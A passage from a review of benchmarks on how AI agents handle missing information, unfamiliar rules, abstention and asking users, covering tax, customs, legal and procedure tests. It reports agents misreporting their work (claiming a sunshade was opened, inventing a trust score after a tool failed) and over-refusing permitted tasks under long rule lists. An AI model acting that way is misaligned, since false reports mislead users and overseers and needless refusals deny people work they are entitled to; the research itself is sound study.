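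Afane and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their models often flagged claims for not showing whether the worker was available for work or had earned enough to qualify. Adjudicators do check these things, but the researchers wanted to test other gaps, so the explicit instructions told the models to assume that both conditions were met. Whether a fact counts as missing thus depends partly on what the reader may assume. An agent in an unfamiliar office may not know what it can assume there, and could fail by asking about too much or too little.

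### Why the results on missing facts differ

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It deferred in 30 percent of the incomplete unemployment cases with the ordinary prompt, but abstained on 60 percent of the tax cases with a missing number. The most likely explanation is the wording of the task. Sadowski and Chudziak told the models how and when to abstain. In their ordinary prompt, Afane and colleagues asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention "inconclusive" as a possible answer.

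The explicit instructions support this explanation, because they raised correct deferrals in all three models that received them, with the claims and law unchanged. But the instructions changed several things at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of permission to abstain. The type of missing fact probably matters too, since a model can't calculate tax on an unknown income but can still write a plausible ruling on a pay cut without knowing what happened to the other workers.

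An answer format can also lead a model to supply a missing fact. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a tax question after removing the user's residency. The model entered "resident" in a required residency field in all 15 runs in which it had read the user's profile. A field that accepts "unknown" would at least let the model report that the residency is missing.

Models given such an option may not use it. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings, or legal conclusions, each passage cited. The right holding was missing from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. A missing holding differs from a missing fact because every remaining holding looks like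 a possible answer.

Demir also tested models built to return a probability for each option. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the questions that had no right option, but it rejected the right holding in 26 percent of the others. The unemployment cases showed the same trade-off. The probabilities are useful in practice because an office can choose its own threshold for accepting an answer.

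The unemployment and tax experiments predate stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the percentages they report are not estimates of how those models would perform. Demir's October 2026 tests included newer models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but these were inexpensive models run with little reasoning. The effects of changing the task appeared in models from several companies, so they will probably appear in newer models too, even if the exact percentages differ.

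### Pricing mistakes in dollars

The value of deferring also depends on what a mistake costs. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) used penalties from the tax code as a guide to that cost when comparing systems on 100 SARA cases. Every case had a definite answer, so deferral was meant to catch the model's own mistakes.

They compared three ways of using a model:

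- The model reads the statute and the case, and calculates the tax directly.
- The model translates both into a program in Prolog, a language for stating facts and logical rules, and a separate engine runs the program.
- People translate the statute in advance, and the model translates only the facts of the case, guided by the five most similar solved cases.

If a program failed to run properly or took longer than 10 seconds, the system deferred to a tax expert. In some versions, the model also made two separate attempts, and the system deferred unless both gave the same answer. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

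Jurayj and colleagues then assigned each case a cost:

- If the calculated tax is too high, the cost is the excess.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10 percent of the correct tax, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall.
- If the system defers, the cost is $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes.
- A correct answer or a smaller shortfall costs nothing.

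The average of these costs is the break-even price, the least a company could charge per return if it paid for its system's mistakes and for the expert.

Suppose five taxpayers each owe $10,000. The system calculates $10,600 for the first, which costs $600. It calculates $4,000 for the second, a shortfall of $6,000, which costs $1,200. It calculates $7,000 for the third, which costs nothing because the shortfall is below $5,000. It defers on the fourth, at a cost of $270, and gets the fifth right. The total is $2,070, so the break-even price is $414 per taxpayer, compared with $270 each for sending everyone to an expert.

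| System | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| o3, translates statute and case | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-4.1, prepared statute, one attempt | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, prepared statute, two attempts | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, direct calculation and prepared statute must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
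| GPT-5, prepared statute, one attempt | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, prepared statute, two attempts | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

GPT-5's direct calculations and o3's programs were right almost equally often, but GPT-5's price was more than six times as high. GPT-5 answered every case, and its mistakes cost slightly more than sending every taxpayer to an expert would have.

A second attempt greatly lowered GPT-4.1's price. The part due to mistakes fell from $234.49 per case to $2.28, while the part due to deferrals rose from $13.50 to $37.80. A few very large errors must have caused most of the one-attempt price, which makes that price uncertain, with a margin of error of $342.

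For GPT-5, the second attempt raised the total cost by $13.50 per case because the model deferred five more times. Wrong answers fell from 9 to 6, but the cost of mistakes stayed at $2.28 per case, so the errors it removed were apparently small shortfalls that cost nothing. In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues attribute the $15.78 total to the version with two attempts, but their published table lists it for the single attempt. The table must be right, because the ten deferrals in the version with two attempts cost $27 per case on their own.

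Requiring two different methods to agree was the safest option for GPT-4.1. It left no wrong answers, but the system deferred on more than half the cases. Demir found a similar tradeoff with legal holdings. Accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a probability-based model agreed reduced wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of questions, but raised unnecessary referrals to a person from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is much worse than a referral.

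The dollar figures depend on some generous assumptions. The formula assigns no cost to smaller underpayments, although a taxpayer may later owe interest on them. It sets the cost of a deferral at $270, which leaves out the 13 hours the average American spends on filing. On the other hand, it assumes that the government penalizes every large shortfall and never refunds an overpayment. A company could substitute its own figures and apply the same expected-value reasoning as in the deposit example.

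The lowest prices also required people to translate the statute and solve similar cases in advance. An agent that meets an unfamiliar rule system has neither the translation nor the solved cases, so the versions in which the model translates everything itself are a closer comparison. The lowest price among those versions was $47.43, with o3.

A program is easier to inspect than a model's reasoning, but it can run without errors and still misstate the law. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a reference program for a SARA case about a married couple with $42,876 of taxable income. The program correctly confirmed that they owed $7,208, but it could also derive other amounts from the same facts. Checking only whether it accepted the right answer would have missed this fault. Deferring when a program crashes would also have missed it, because this one ran normally.

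## Tests on forms, classification codes and written procedures

The benefits and tax cases above each required one decision or one figure. Real paperwork has many parts that depend on one another, such as the linked lines of a tax return. Tests of such paperwork are closer to what agents do for users, but most score only the finished product. A wrong line on a form doesn't show whether the model registered any doubt about it, so the evidence about recognition comes mainly from the kinds of mistakes models make.

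### Tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models complete data for 51 invented American taxpayers and asked for each one's 2024 federal tax return. A return counted as right only if every line checked on the main form, Form 1040, matched exactly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32 percent of the returns right. It got 81 percent of individual lines right, but one early mistake can make many later lines wrong.

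Those models are now out of date, but some of their mistakes are still instructive. The instructions for Form 1040 require anyone with less than $100,000 of taxable income to look up their tax in a printed table. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets to an income of $26,000 and got $2,789, but the table gives $2,792. The two answers are so close that nothing about the result suggests a more specific rule exists. Allowing an error of $5 on each line would have raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 32 to 52 percent.

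Gemini 2.5 Flash made a different kind of mistake on Form 8962, which calculates a tax credit for health insurance. The prompt listed the lines of Form 1040 but not those of Form 8962, so the model had to supply them from memory. It put income on line 1 and household size on line 2, which reverses the real order. It made line 3 the ratio of income to the poverty line instead of total household income. It also used the 2024 poverty line of $15,060, but the 2024 form uses the 2023 figure of $14,580.

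The model had made up its own version of Form 8962. Each line had a plausible label and a definite value, so a taxpayer who had never seen the real form would have had no reason to doubt it. An agent that recognized it didn't know the form would have downloaded a blank copy. Without a search tool, the model could only have warned that it was working from memory, and the scoring gave no credit for a warning.

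Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested newer models on TaxCalcBench returns for 2025, with and without web search.

| Model | Returns right, no search | Returns right, web search | Lines right, no search | Lines right, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 84% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 84% | 84% |

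Without search, these models did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had on the 2024 returns. The 2025 returns may be harder, though, because Congress had changed the rules, for example by raising the cap on the state and local tax deduction to $40,000, and because the newer set also includes state returns. Bock and colleagues chose these models because their training data covered the whole tax year.

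The gain from search suggests that the returns required rules or tables that the models had neither learned nor received in the prompt. Search helped GPT-6 much more than it helped Fable 5.1. Fable may have searched too rarely or used the results poorly, but the score for the finished return doesn't show which.

Han and colleagues got better results by having models turn the forms into a program, with a small function for each line. They ran the program on returns with known answers, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. GPT-6's program then got every return in a separate test set right. The comparison with 66 percent is inexact because the set sizes seem to differ. The percentages for the programs fit a set of 40 returns, and those for the models alone fit a set of 50, although the paper gives the number as 51.

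The solved returns reveal mistakes without relying on the model's confidence, but an agent in an unfamiliar tax system may not have solved returns to check against. Even before any corrections, GPT-6's program got 95 percent of returns right, compared with 53 percent for Opus 5.5's program and 55 percent for Fable 5.1's.

### Research on corporate tax

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents that can search the web, fetch documents and retrieve laws by citation. It has 193 private questions about American tax, mostly corporate tax. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each question, averaging about 24 points. A language model grades only the final written answer.

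About 40 percent of the points are mandatory, and an answer that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise,

task score = share of weighted points earned × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of cited sources that are real)

An answer that earns 80 percent of the points keeps that score if all its sources are real, but drops to 68 percent if half are real and 56 percent if none are. A source counts as real if the citation leads to an authoritative document, even if the document doesn't support the claim. The checklist therefore has to catch errors about real laws. In the experiment on Los Angeles, London and Sydney, these errors were far more common than invented laws.

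The tool that retrieves laws by citation may do more to prevent confabulation than the scoring does. If an agent requests a regulation under a number that doesn't exist, the request fails, and the agent can correct itself before it answers. Across the 18 models, about 800 requests failed because the citation couldn't be matched to a law, or roughly one for every four questions attempted.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 78 percent, but only 49 percent of its answers satisfied every point on the checklist. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and satisfied every point in 21 percent of them. Vals AI considers this consistent with the model leaving out required points rather than getting them wrong.

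One published sample question is about how New York and California treat a tax credit that a business passes on to its partners, and whether a partner can get any excess refunded. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those missed the same mandatory point, which was how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. The question doesn't mention that situation, so an agent has to recognize without prompting that the answer must cover it, just as it has to recognize that a Colorado tenant must send a notice before suing.

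Models that did more research didn't reliably find the missing point. GPT-5.6 Terra used its tools 95 times on this question and scored zero, while Muse Spark 1.3 used them 19 times and scored 79 percent. Across the whole test, GPT-5.6 Sol used its tools about twice as often as the three leading models but scored 68 percent.

### Customs codes

Customs codes are especially easy to confabulate, because almost any string of digits looks like one. US codes have ten digits, of which the first six follow an international system and the last four are specific to the United States. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) collected 18,731 US customs rulings on product codes and tested models on 200 of them.

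| Model | First six digits right | All ten digits right |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, trained on other rulings | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| GPT-5 | 111 of 200 (55.5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 of 200 (31%) | 27 of 200 (13.5%) |

GPT-5 did almost as well as the specially trained model on the first six digits, which are international, but worse on the American digits that follow. It got the American digits wrong in 61 of the 111 cases where the first six were right, much as a model might know general landlord law but not the city's ordinance. Six digits and advice to check the rest would have served an importer better than a full code. Even the 40 percent figure may be too high for unfamiliar products, because the researchers split the rulings at random, so similar products probably appear in both the training and test sets.

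HSCodeComp, another benchmark, tests whether agents can assign the right tariff codes to 632 products from an online marketplace. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* that the best agent in the benchmark's original tests got 46.8 percent of ten-digit codes right, compared with 95 percent for experienced human experts. Their own system, built with Chinese customs officials, got 64.2 percent right, but they scored only the first six digits, which is easier.

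Zhang and colleagues warn that models without access to the official tariff readily invent codes. Checking each code against the tariff would catch invented codes, but not real codes assigned to the wrong product. For example, a 1.75-millimeter plastic filament made of polylactic acid belongs under the heading for plastic filaments, because a note in the tariff gives the product's form priority over its material. The code for polylactic acid is valid and seems to fit, so a model that has learned it has no obvious reason to look for the note.

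The system therefore retrieves about 40 possible headings for every product, whether or not the model signals uncertainty. It narrows them to ten, loads the relevant notes, and narrows the list again to three before choosing a code. The right six-digit code was among its top three choices for 78.3 percent of products, so a customs broker who was shown all three would have caught some of its mistakes.

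The 64.2 percent figure may understate the system's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reviewed all 226 products on which the system disagreed with the benchmark and concluded that some of the benchmark's codes may be wrong. They present this finding as preliminary, and they were judging their own system.

### Written procedures

Two benchmarks, SOPBench and SOP-Bench, test whether an agent can follow a standard operating procedure, the written steps an organization requires for a task. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOPBench under an earlier name, with 663 tasks at places such as a bank, a library and a motor vehicle department.

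In one task, a user asks to book a driving test. The rules in the prompt require the agent to verify that the user is old enough, is eligible for the test and has requested a valid time. The researchers vary which conditions hold, so sometimes the agent should book the test and sometimes it should refuse. To pass, it must make the required checks in the right order, take no forbidden action and leave the database in the correct state, so an agent that guesses correctly without checking fails.

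GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 percent. The most common error was skipping required checks or doing them in the wrong order. When a simulated user kept pressing for a forbidden action, Claude's pass rate on healthcare tasks fell from 51 to 26 percent. These models are old, and the prompt contained all the rules. The results therefore concern applying known rules, which agents must also do after looking up unfamiliar ones.

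A single pass rate can hide opposite kinds of error. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports them separately for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 SOPBench tasks. The table compares the agent's performance with and without the rules in its prompt.

| Number of rules | Permitted tasks completed, without rules | Permitted tasks completed, with rules | Forbidden tasks blocked, without rules | Forbidden tasks blocked, with rules |
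|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93% | 87% | 79% | 100% |
| 3–4 | 82% | 62% | 44% | 98% |
| 5–6 | 84% | 73% | 29% | 83% |
| 7–9 | 90% | 48% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 18% | 0% | 84% |

The rules prevented most forbidden actions, but also many permitted ones. With ten or more rules, the agent completed only 18 percent of the tasks it was allowed to do, although it completed all of them without the rules. A program that checked each action against the rules let every one of these tasks through, so the rules did not prohibit them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to over-refusal.

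A low error rate in judging each rule could explain much of this. If the agent had a 9 percent chance of wrongly deciding that any given rule blocked the task, it would complete about 87 percent of tasks with one or two rules, 47 percent with eight and 32 percent with twelve. The observed 18 percent is lower still, so long lists of rules may also make each judgment less reliable.

Adding a second model to judge each action made the agent more cautious without making it more useful. On average across the seven domains, this setup blocked 98 percent of forbidden tasks but completed only 24 percent of permitted ones. If both kinds of request were equally common, it would handle 61 percent correctly, about the same as an agent that had never seen the rules. Newer models may refuse less often, but a test made up mostly of forbidden requests would not show whether they do.

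*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents at Amazon on 1,811 tasks from ten invented industrial procedures, such as inspecting aircraft and classifying dangerous goods. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, one succeeded in 27 percent of tasks and the other in 48 percent.

Nandi and colleagues also report how many tasks each agent completed and how many of those it got right. These figures resemble coverage and accuracy on the questions answered, although an agent may leave a task unfinished because a tool fails rather than because it abstains. One agent completed 60 percent of the email-sorting tasks and got all of those right. The other completed every aircraft inspection task but got only 1 percent right, so completing a task was no evidence that the agent had followed the procedure.

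In a content moderation task, an agent made up a user's trust score, on a scale of 0 to 100, after the tool that calculates it failed. The failed call should have made it obvious that the score was missing, so the agent seems to have noticed but continued anyway, much like the models in the tax experiment that returned $0 for an unknown income.

### Errors within a legal agent's work

An agent can also reach a correct result through faulty work. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined each step that agents took on 3,414 Chinese legal tasks. A language model compared the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and searches, with a checklist that legal experts had reviewed, and marked where each error occurred.

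The benchmark distinguishes 27 kinds of error. Nineteen are legal errors, such as an invented statute, a wrong deadline or the wrong court. The other eight are errors in the agent's process, such as misreading a search result or reaching a conclusion too early. Zhou and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, so their figures include ordinary mistakes and omissions as well as confabulation.

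Even the best of the 18 systems made at least one error in 89 percent of its runs. On average, 68 percent of correct answers to questions with a definite answer followed reasoning that contained a legal error, and 37 percent followed a process error. An office that checked only the final answers would have missed these errors.

These rates are too high to apply to everyday legal work, because Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice or similar question only if six other models had each failed it four times. Counting runs with at least one error also magnifies any false alarms by the grading model. If it wrongly reported each of the 19 legal errors 5 percent of the time, it would report at least one in 62 percent of runs that had none. But on average, every system made at least a quarter of the kinds of legal error that could apply to a task, far more than false alarms at that rate would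 produce.

Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about which remedy to pursue appeared in the same run 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. So if a reviewer or an automatic check finds a wrong deadline, the rest of the procedure is worth rechecking, even if the agent expressed no doubt about it.

### Which responses earn credit

Responding to a gap can raise an agent's score directly, because the response itself earns points, or indirectly, because it leads to a better final result. The table shows which applies in each test.

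| Test | Abstaining or refusing | Asking the user | Looking things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxCalcBench, Bock and colleagues | No | No | No search tool in 2025; indirectly in the 2026 tests with search |
| Tax Agent Bench, Vals AI | No | No | Indirectly, and through citations to real sources |
| ATLAS, Yuvraj and Devarakonda | No | No | No |
| HSCodeComp, as used by Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Indirectly; the system always does it |
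| SOPBench, Li and colleagues | Yes, if the rules forbid the request | No | Yes, the agent must check the user's records |
| SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues | No, but reports unfinished tasks separately | No; one agent got automatic replies | Indirectly |
| LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues | No | No | Indirectly; misused search results count as errors |

Most of these tests score a blank the same as a wrong answer, so an agent loses little or nothing by guessing. On Tax Agent Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra ran out of time on 18 questions and got zero for each, the same score as for an answer that misses a mandatory point. Excluding those questions would raise its average from 65 to 72 percent.

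None of the tests rewards an agent for asking the user a question. DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), still in development in July 2026, is meant to. Each case will withhold some of the taxpayer's information until the agent requests it.

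## Tests of whether agents look things up or ask for help

Tests can check whether an agent with tools chooses correctly between searching, asking the user and stopping. Early tests mostly removed a tool to see whether the model would try to use it anyway. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) cites ToolSandbox and BFCLv3 as examples and notes that they omit subtler problems, such as a tool that returns incomplete data. In newer tests, the agent encounters such gaps while working on a longer task.

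### Asking a person about hidden gaps

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI took 300 tasks that strong models could solve, half on fixing software and half on writing database queries. They removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each task. Of the 1,131 resulting gaps, 42 percent are missing details, 36 percent are ambiguous requests and 22 percent are contradictions. One question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

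The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by a second language model. This model compared each question with the list of gaps and supplied the missing information if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5 percent of the time without this help, so agents could rarely succeed by guessing the missing information.

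Many of the gaps become apparent only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63 percent of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. Similarly, an agent handling a deposit claim would have to read Colorado's rule to learn that it needs the date the key was returned, so a fixed list of questions at the start would not be enough.

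Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 8 percent and its recall is 80 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with five questions scores 80 percent. Both agents would still fail the task, which can't be solved until every gap is resolved. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a tenant would probably rather answer an unnecessary question than lose a claim over a missing fact.

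The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts. The middle columns show the recall and precision of each model's questions on database tasks.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 72% | 3% |
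| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 69% | 12% |

Across both kinds of task, the models solved 75 to 89 percent when they had full information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask.

Missed gaps alone could explain most of this drop. An agent with a 62 percent chance of finding each gap would find all four gaps in a typical database task about 15 percent of the time. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 38 percent of the time, which matches Claude Opus 4.6's score. The same calculation gives 34 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also matches its score. The matches are this close partly by luck, since some gaps are easier to find than others. But the calculation shows that an agent with a moderate rate of missed gaps can fail most attempts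 at a task that has several of them, as a deposit claim or a tax return does.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom asked and mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude more often acknowledged a problem in its reasoning but did not act on it. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* did much the same when they noted that a figure was missing and then assumed a value.

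Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Under the first two rules, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant, so the training favored asking when in doubt. The model's questions improved, and it solved more new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than where database queries tend to go wrong. The training has not been tested on tasks like filling out a benefits form.

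### Newer models and different instructions

Newer models do much better. In the current table on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder leads with 80 percent, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 77 percent and Grok 4.7 with 76 percent. These scores appear to count tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, as before. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent in the table, compared with 24 percent in the paper, so the testing conditions have probably changed. But even within the current table, Fable 5.2 solved about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

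A user normally gets one attempt. If the three attempts at a task are independent, a score of 77 percent means a single attempt succeeds between 39 and 77 percent of the time, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Models that abstain well on factual questions aren't necessarily good at asking for help. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score listed for AA-Omniscience v1.1, but it solved 50 percent of tasks on HiL-Bench. That was well below Fable 5.2, which comes from a line of models that guess far more often on AA-Omniscience. Carbon may have failed some tasks for other reasons, such as coding errors. Still, declining to state a fact from memory and finding a gap in instructions seem to be partly separate skills.

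The software around a model matters too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (May 2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial coding products, most of which have their own tool for asking the user. With standard settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 3 percent. Some of the products discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code, which is when many of the gaps appear.

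Trinh and colleagues then added detailed instructions about asking questions and a separate tool for asking them. Codex rose to 53 percent, but Claude Code reached only 15 percent. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it did not ask, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

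Explicit instructions had a similarly large effect in the Colorado unemployment cases, so a low score under ordinary settings doesn't show that a model can't find gaps. But a rule against inference suits HiL-Bench unusually well, because its designers made sure the environment never contains the answer. In a tenant's case, the answer is often in the lease, and an agent under the same rule would keep asking the tenant for dates it could have read there.

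### Admitting that something is unavailable

Sometimes neither searching nor asking will help, and the agent should say that it can't do what the user wants. *CAR-bench* tests this with a simulated in-car voice assistant that has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. Kirmayr and colleagues wrote 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that they made impossible by removing a tool, an option within a tool or a piece of information, and 50 with an ambiguous request.

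In one example on the project's website, Kirmayr and colleagues describe a user who wanted the sunroof half open. The rules required the sunshade to be open first, but the agent had no tool for opening it. The agent opened the sunroof anyway and told the user the sunshade was fully open.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the average success rate in a single run, the share of tasks with at least one success and the share with three.

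| Model | Impossible tasks: single run | At least one of three | All three | Ambiguous tasks: single run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 82% | 60% | 46% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 81% | 57% | 56% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 71% | 48% | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 45% | 31% | 34% | 46% | 22% |

GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 22 percent of the impossible tasks, so a developer who tried each task once could easily see the agent admit that a tool was missing and wrongly conclude that it always would. The website slightly overstates the problem by saying that the best model still hallucinates 40 percent of the time. GPT-5 failed 40 percent of the tasks at least once in three runs, but 26 percent in a single run.

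The older GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it had no tool for. GPT-5 was more likely to silently skip a required step it couldn't perform, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. Skipped steps would be harder for users to catch, like the missing notice in a Colorado deposit claim.

For the ambiguous tasks, the agent had to check the information already available to it before asking the driver. One user asked the agent to open the sunroof and had a stored preference for 50 percent, but the agent never looked it up and opened the sunroof fully. About 90 percent of GPT-5's failures on these tasks came from acting or asking before gathering the available information. An agent would make the same mistake if it asked a tenant for the move-out date without first opening the lease file.

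In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made agents more consistent without retraining the model. Their system compares successful and failed runs, writes short notes on what made the difference, and gives the agent the relevant notes at each turn. In one example, a driver wanted the front window defrosted. The rules required a higher fan speed, but the fan control was missing. Without the notes, GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster and reported success, but with them it explained why it couldn't comply.

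With the notes, the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed in all three runs rose from 60 to 95 percent, but the system had written the notes using those same tasks. On 30 hidden tasks, the notes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50 to 70 percent (15 tasks to 21). The hidden tasks are better evidence of how well the method works on new requests, though the sample is small. An agent working under unfamiliar rules would not have a record of past runs to learn from.

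### Questions the agent cannot answer

An agent may also receive a question it lacks the information to answer. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such moments from longer tasks and asked different models for the next action from the same point. In one case, an agent needed a list of people who had attended a meeting and contacted a colleague, who asked which department had organized it. The answer was not in the agent's instructions or earlier messages.

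A language model graded the responses to these questions as follows:

- An agent gets 2 points if it recognizes that it can't answer and asks for the information.
- It gets 1 point if it acknowledges the question but doesn't make clear that it lacks the information.
- It gets 0 points if it invents an answer, ignores the question or ends the task early.

In the meeting example, a DeepSeek model replied that the engineering department had organized the meeting, and scored 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the person who had assigned the task, and scored 2. An agent filling in an online form faces the same situation whenever a required field needs information the user never mentioned.

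On questions of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0 in 33 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 32 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 37 percent. Judging from the average scores, Gemini earned full marks in about 49 percent of cases and Claude in about 37 percent. The gap between them is wider for full marks than for zeros because more of Claude's responses were evasive. The grader agreed with human judgments on only 76 percent of a sample of 160 responses from the whole benchmark, so small differences mean little. The models are also long out of date, but the three grades are still useful because a pass-or-fail grade would treat an evasive reply the same as an invented fact.

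### Searching an unfamiliar body of rules

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to an unknown rule system, because it uses a fictional bank. The researchers wrote 698 documents about the bank's products, policies and internal procedures, with help from language models. They then gave agents 97 customer requests, such as replacing a card or disputing a payment. Each request required about 19 of the documents on average. Many of the agents' tools appeared only in the documents, so an agent could not carry out a procedure it had not read. An agent passed only if the bank's records were correct at the end.

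No model could have learned this bank's rules in training. Without the documents, models passed about 2 percent of the tasks on average. They would score roughly the same by passing only the two tasks that check whether an agent makes up missing information.

Shi and colleagues also ran a version in which they gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, so it did not have to search. The table compares this with a version in which the agent searched the documents as files on a computer, which was usually the most successful method.

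| Model | Right documents supplied | Agent must search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 14.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 15.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 25.5% | 7.2 points |

Most of the failures came from misapplying the rules. Even with the right documents, the best model failed about 60 percent of the tasks. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent needs to handle the increase first, but many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked. In another task, the agent opens a dispute and learns that it is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved it, and many agents paid the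 credit without checking.

Agents also had trouble finding the rules. Using the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57 percent of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off retrieved only 28 percent. Much of that difference must come from what the models searched for and whether they tried again. When agents were given all 698 documents at once, the best models passed only about 12 percent of tasks, fewer than when they searched.

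The scores don't show how often agents failed to search at all, because supplying the documents fixes both that problem and unsuccessful searches. Shi and colleagues therefore had language models explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. About 23 percent involved inefficient searching or an unwarranted assumption. For example, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, without naming a type of account. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also described referral bonuses for other accounts. An agent handling a Chicago security deposit makes the same mistake if it checks Illinois law but not the city's.

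Agents have since improved at both searching and applying what they find. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company that made the test, reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4 percent of tasks while searching 9.1 times per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Weaker agents tended to search once at the start, while stronger ones searched again when the customer revealed something new. Qwen3.8 Max now has the best score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, passing 51.3 percent of tasks.

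The bank test is easier than real law in one respect, because two reviewers checked that each request had a correct outcome and that the documents were enough to reach it. Nobody has done this for a city's housing rules, where an official summary can be years out of date.

### Searching too much

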